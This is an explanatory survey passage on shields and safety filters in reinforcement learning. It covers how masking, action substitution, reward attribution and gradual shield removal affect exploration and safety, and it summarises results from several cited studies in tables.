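Reducing wasted episodes helps most when a learner rarely finds a reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with three regions that an agent can enter from its starting point. One is a harmless dead end, one always leads to the goal, and one carries a small risk of disaster. An agent that chooses at random enters the region that leads to the goal in a third of its episodes. A shield that only prevents disaster blocks the risky region but leaves the dead end open. A shield that also keeps the goal reachable blocks both, so every episode takes place in the region that leads to the goal.

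They tested such shields in six grid environments where the agent cannot observe the full state. Most of their results come from training for 5,000 episodes with REINFORCE, an algorithm that updates the policy after complete episodes. In an obstacle course, a random agent without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the goal after about 47 steps. The shield also greatly sped up learning in this environment.

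Shields can also improve the final policy. In a task where the agent must get past moving robots, an agent without a shield settled in a corner that the robots could not reach. It earned −100 there, while the best policy earns 991.

The chance of reaching the reward did not always predict the gain in learning speed. In the Evade task, the shield raised a random agent's chance of reaching the goal from about 1% to 8% but improved the trained agent only marginally. The expected wait for the first success fell from 100 episodes to about 13, a saving of fewer than 90 of the 5,000 training episodes and less than the interval between evaluations. Carr and colleagues point out that the shield in Evade often blocks nothing, and that the collisions it prevents are unlikely anyway.

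### The same allowed actions, different learning

Two shields that allow exactly the same actions can lead to very different exploration, depending on how the designer connects them to the learner. Suppose every state has five actions, the shield allows only a and b, and an agent that picks actions at random has to carry out b ten times in a row to reach a reward. If the shield masks the forbidden actions, the agent picks b half the time and succeeds in 1 episode in 1,024. If the shield instead replaces every forbidden action with a, the agent carries out b a fifth of the time and succeeds in about 1 episode in 9.8 million. If the shield replaces each forbidden action with a randomly chosen allowed one, the chance is again 1 in 1,024.

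To mask a neural-network policy, the software sets the scores of forbidden actions to minus infinity before it converts the scores into probabilities. If three actions are equally likely and one is forbidden, their probabilities become 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Masking works well with finitely many actions, but for continuous actions, *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that no efficient general method exists when the set of safe actions differs greatly from a box.

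When a shield replaces an agent's action, the designer has to choose the substitute. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends an action similar to the one the agent proposed or, if the agent ranks its actions, the next best. Pranger and Könighofer's software also supports substituting the safest action, the safe action that the agent currently values most, or a fixed action such as braking. The choice affects safety as well as exploration, because an action barely within the threshold leaves less room for later risks.

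When a shield replaces an action, the learner can also attribute the reward to the wrong action. If a car's agent proposes to accelerate and the shield brakes instead, the learner may attribute the reward for braking to acceleration. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend assigning the reward to the action that the shield carried out.

The benchmark in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* only partly supports this advice. Recording the executed action helped when the safeguard moved the proposal to the nearest safe action, but it made learning worse when the safeguard substituted some other safe action. This may be because the substitute is often an action the current policy would rarely choose, and some algorithms learn poorly from such actions. The best results came from recording the proposed action and subtracting a penalty from its reward whenever the safeguard had changed the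 action.

When a shield replaces several proposed actions with the same safe action, a learner trained without a penalty treats those proposals as equally good. This is called action aliasing. A penalty lets the learner distinguish between them, but the best penalty size depends on the task. In a navigation task in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is at the edge of the safe set. A small penalty led to the best convergence in this task. A larger one might push the agent too far from the edge.

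### Taking the shield away

An agent that has learned behind a shield may never have experienced the consequences of the actions the shield blocks. A designer may still want to remove the shield after training if it is stricter than necessary or takes too much computation to run. Carr and colleagues tried this by switching off the shield after 1,000 of 5,000 episodes, either suddenly or by gradually lowering the probability of applying it. The table gives the number of episodes with a safety violation, averaged over the six environments.

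| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

After the sudden switch, nearly half of the remaining 4,000 training episodes had a violation. The gradual switch avoided almost all of these violations and kept the reward close to that of a permanently shielded agent. There were few violations during training partly because the shield was still active some of the time, but the low number afterwards suggests that the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden actions itself. A shield that is too strict for final use can therefore still help the agent early in training.

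Penalizing an agent for blocked actions may not remove its need for a shield. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), agents learned a two-player version of the game Snake, some of which received negative rewards for blocked actions. The results suggested that the agents still needed the shield after training.

How an agent learns from a shield can make a large difference. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots to cross an area with four obstacles. A safety filter corrected the robots' actions during training, and the researchers removed it before testing the policies in 300 episodes. They compared two algorithms. SAC, a standard algorithm, learned from the proposed actions, while IQL learned only from actions that the filter had let through or corrected. Some robots also learned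 to imitate the filter in artificially generated near-collisions.

| Training method | Episodes with a collision | Robots that reached their goals |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 98.3% | 100% |
| IQL | 8.0% | 99.9% |
| SAC with imitation of the filter | 0% | 95.4% |
| IQL with imitation of the filter | 0% | 93.4% |

The SAC robots all reached their goals, so the collisions did not show up in their success rate. Gadipudi and colleagues attribute the collisions partly to action aliasing, in which dangerous proposals received high value estimates because the filter had always corrected them. The training data also contained few near-collisions because the filter had prevented them, a problem that affected IQL too. When the researchers tested the same policies with 16 robots and two obstacles, without further training, both SAC and IQL had a collision in every episode. With imitation of the filter, collisions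 occurred in 13% of SAC episodes and 7% of IQL episodes.

### What the existing comparisons confound

No study seems to have computed several permissiveness measures for many shields and correlated them with a learner's final return or learning speed. The work of Melcer and colleagues on decentralised shields comes close, since it reports both the number of allowed joint actions and the returns of trained agents, but it compares only two shields per task.

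*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) compares measures of conservatism with results for a fixed planner instead of a learner. The planner steers a ball through a maze past a block. Three of the filters tested used different compressed representations of the camera images and the ball's motion, and a fourth, included for reference, was given the block's exact position. The researchers calibrated all four to accept about 2% of unsafe actions. They also grouped similar situations and actions into cells and defined the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. A filter that makes a single decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe actions to accept no unsafe action in the data.

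| Information available to the filter | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's representation | 0.96–0.97 | 30% | 39% |
| A representation trained jointly for planning and safety | 0.94–0.96 | 32% | 32% |
| A separate representation trained for safety | 0.44–0.46 | 19% | 72% |
| The exact state | not given | 26% | 74% |

Among the first three filters, the planner reached more goals when the filter refused fewer safe actions. Three filters would fall in this order by chance one time in six, and the fourth does not fit the pattern. It refused more safe actions than the filter with the separate representation, yet the planner reached about as many goals with it. It also refused almost as many as the filter with the planner's representation, but the planner reached nearly twice as many goals with it. Which actions a filter refuses therefore seems to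 matter more than how many. Mootz and colleagues measured the refusals on random actions, while the planner proposed its own actions, which may explain part of the mismatch.

Most experiments with learners change several things at once. Raising a risk threshold, as in the windy drone demonstration, changes both the agent's freedom and the risk it may take. Shields that learn their model, such as the adaptive shields and those in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, become looser as data accumulate, and the agent improves with the same data. In the slippery-cliff experiment, the shielded agents used a version of the learning algorithm that supports masks, while the unshielded agents used the standard version.

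Studies that vary the shield more systematically often keep the agent fixed. Heck and colleagues compared many shields, but with agents that did not learn during the test. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) covers nine thresholds, with 200 simulated runs per condition, and records whether the system failed, got stuck because the shield blocked every action, or stayed safe. The controller was already trained, so the results do not show how the threshold would have affected learning. In the adaptive-shielding experiments, the researchers did train a new agent for each of ten lookaheads in five environments, but they did not measure how many actions each shield allowed.
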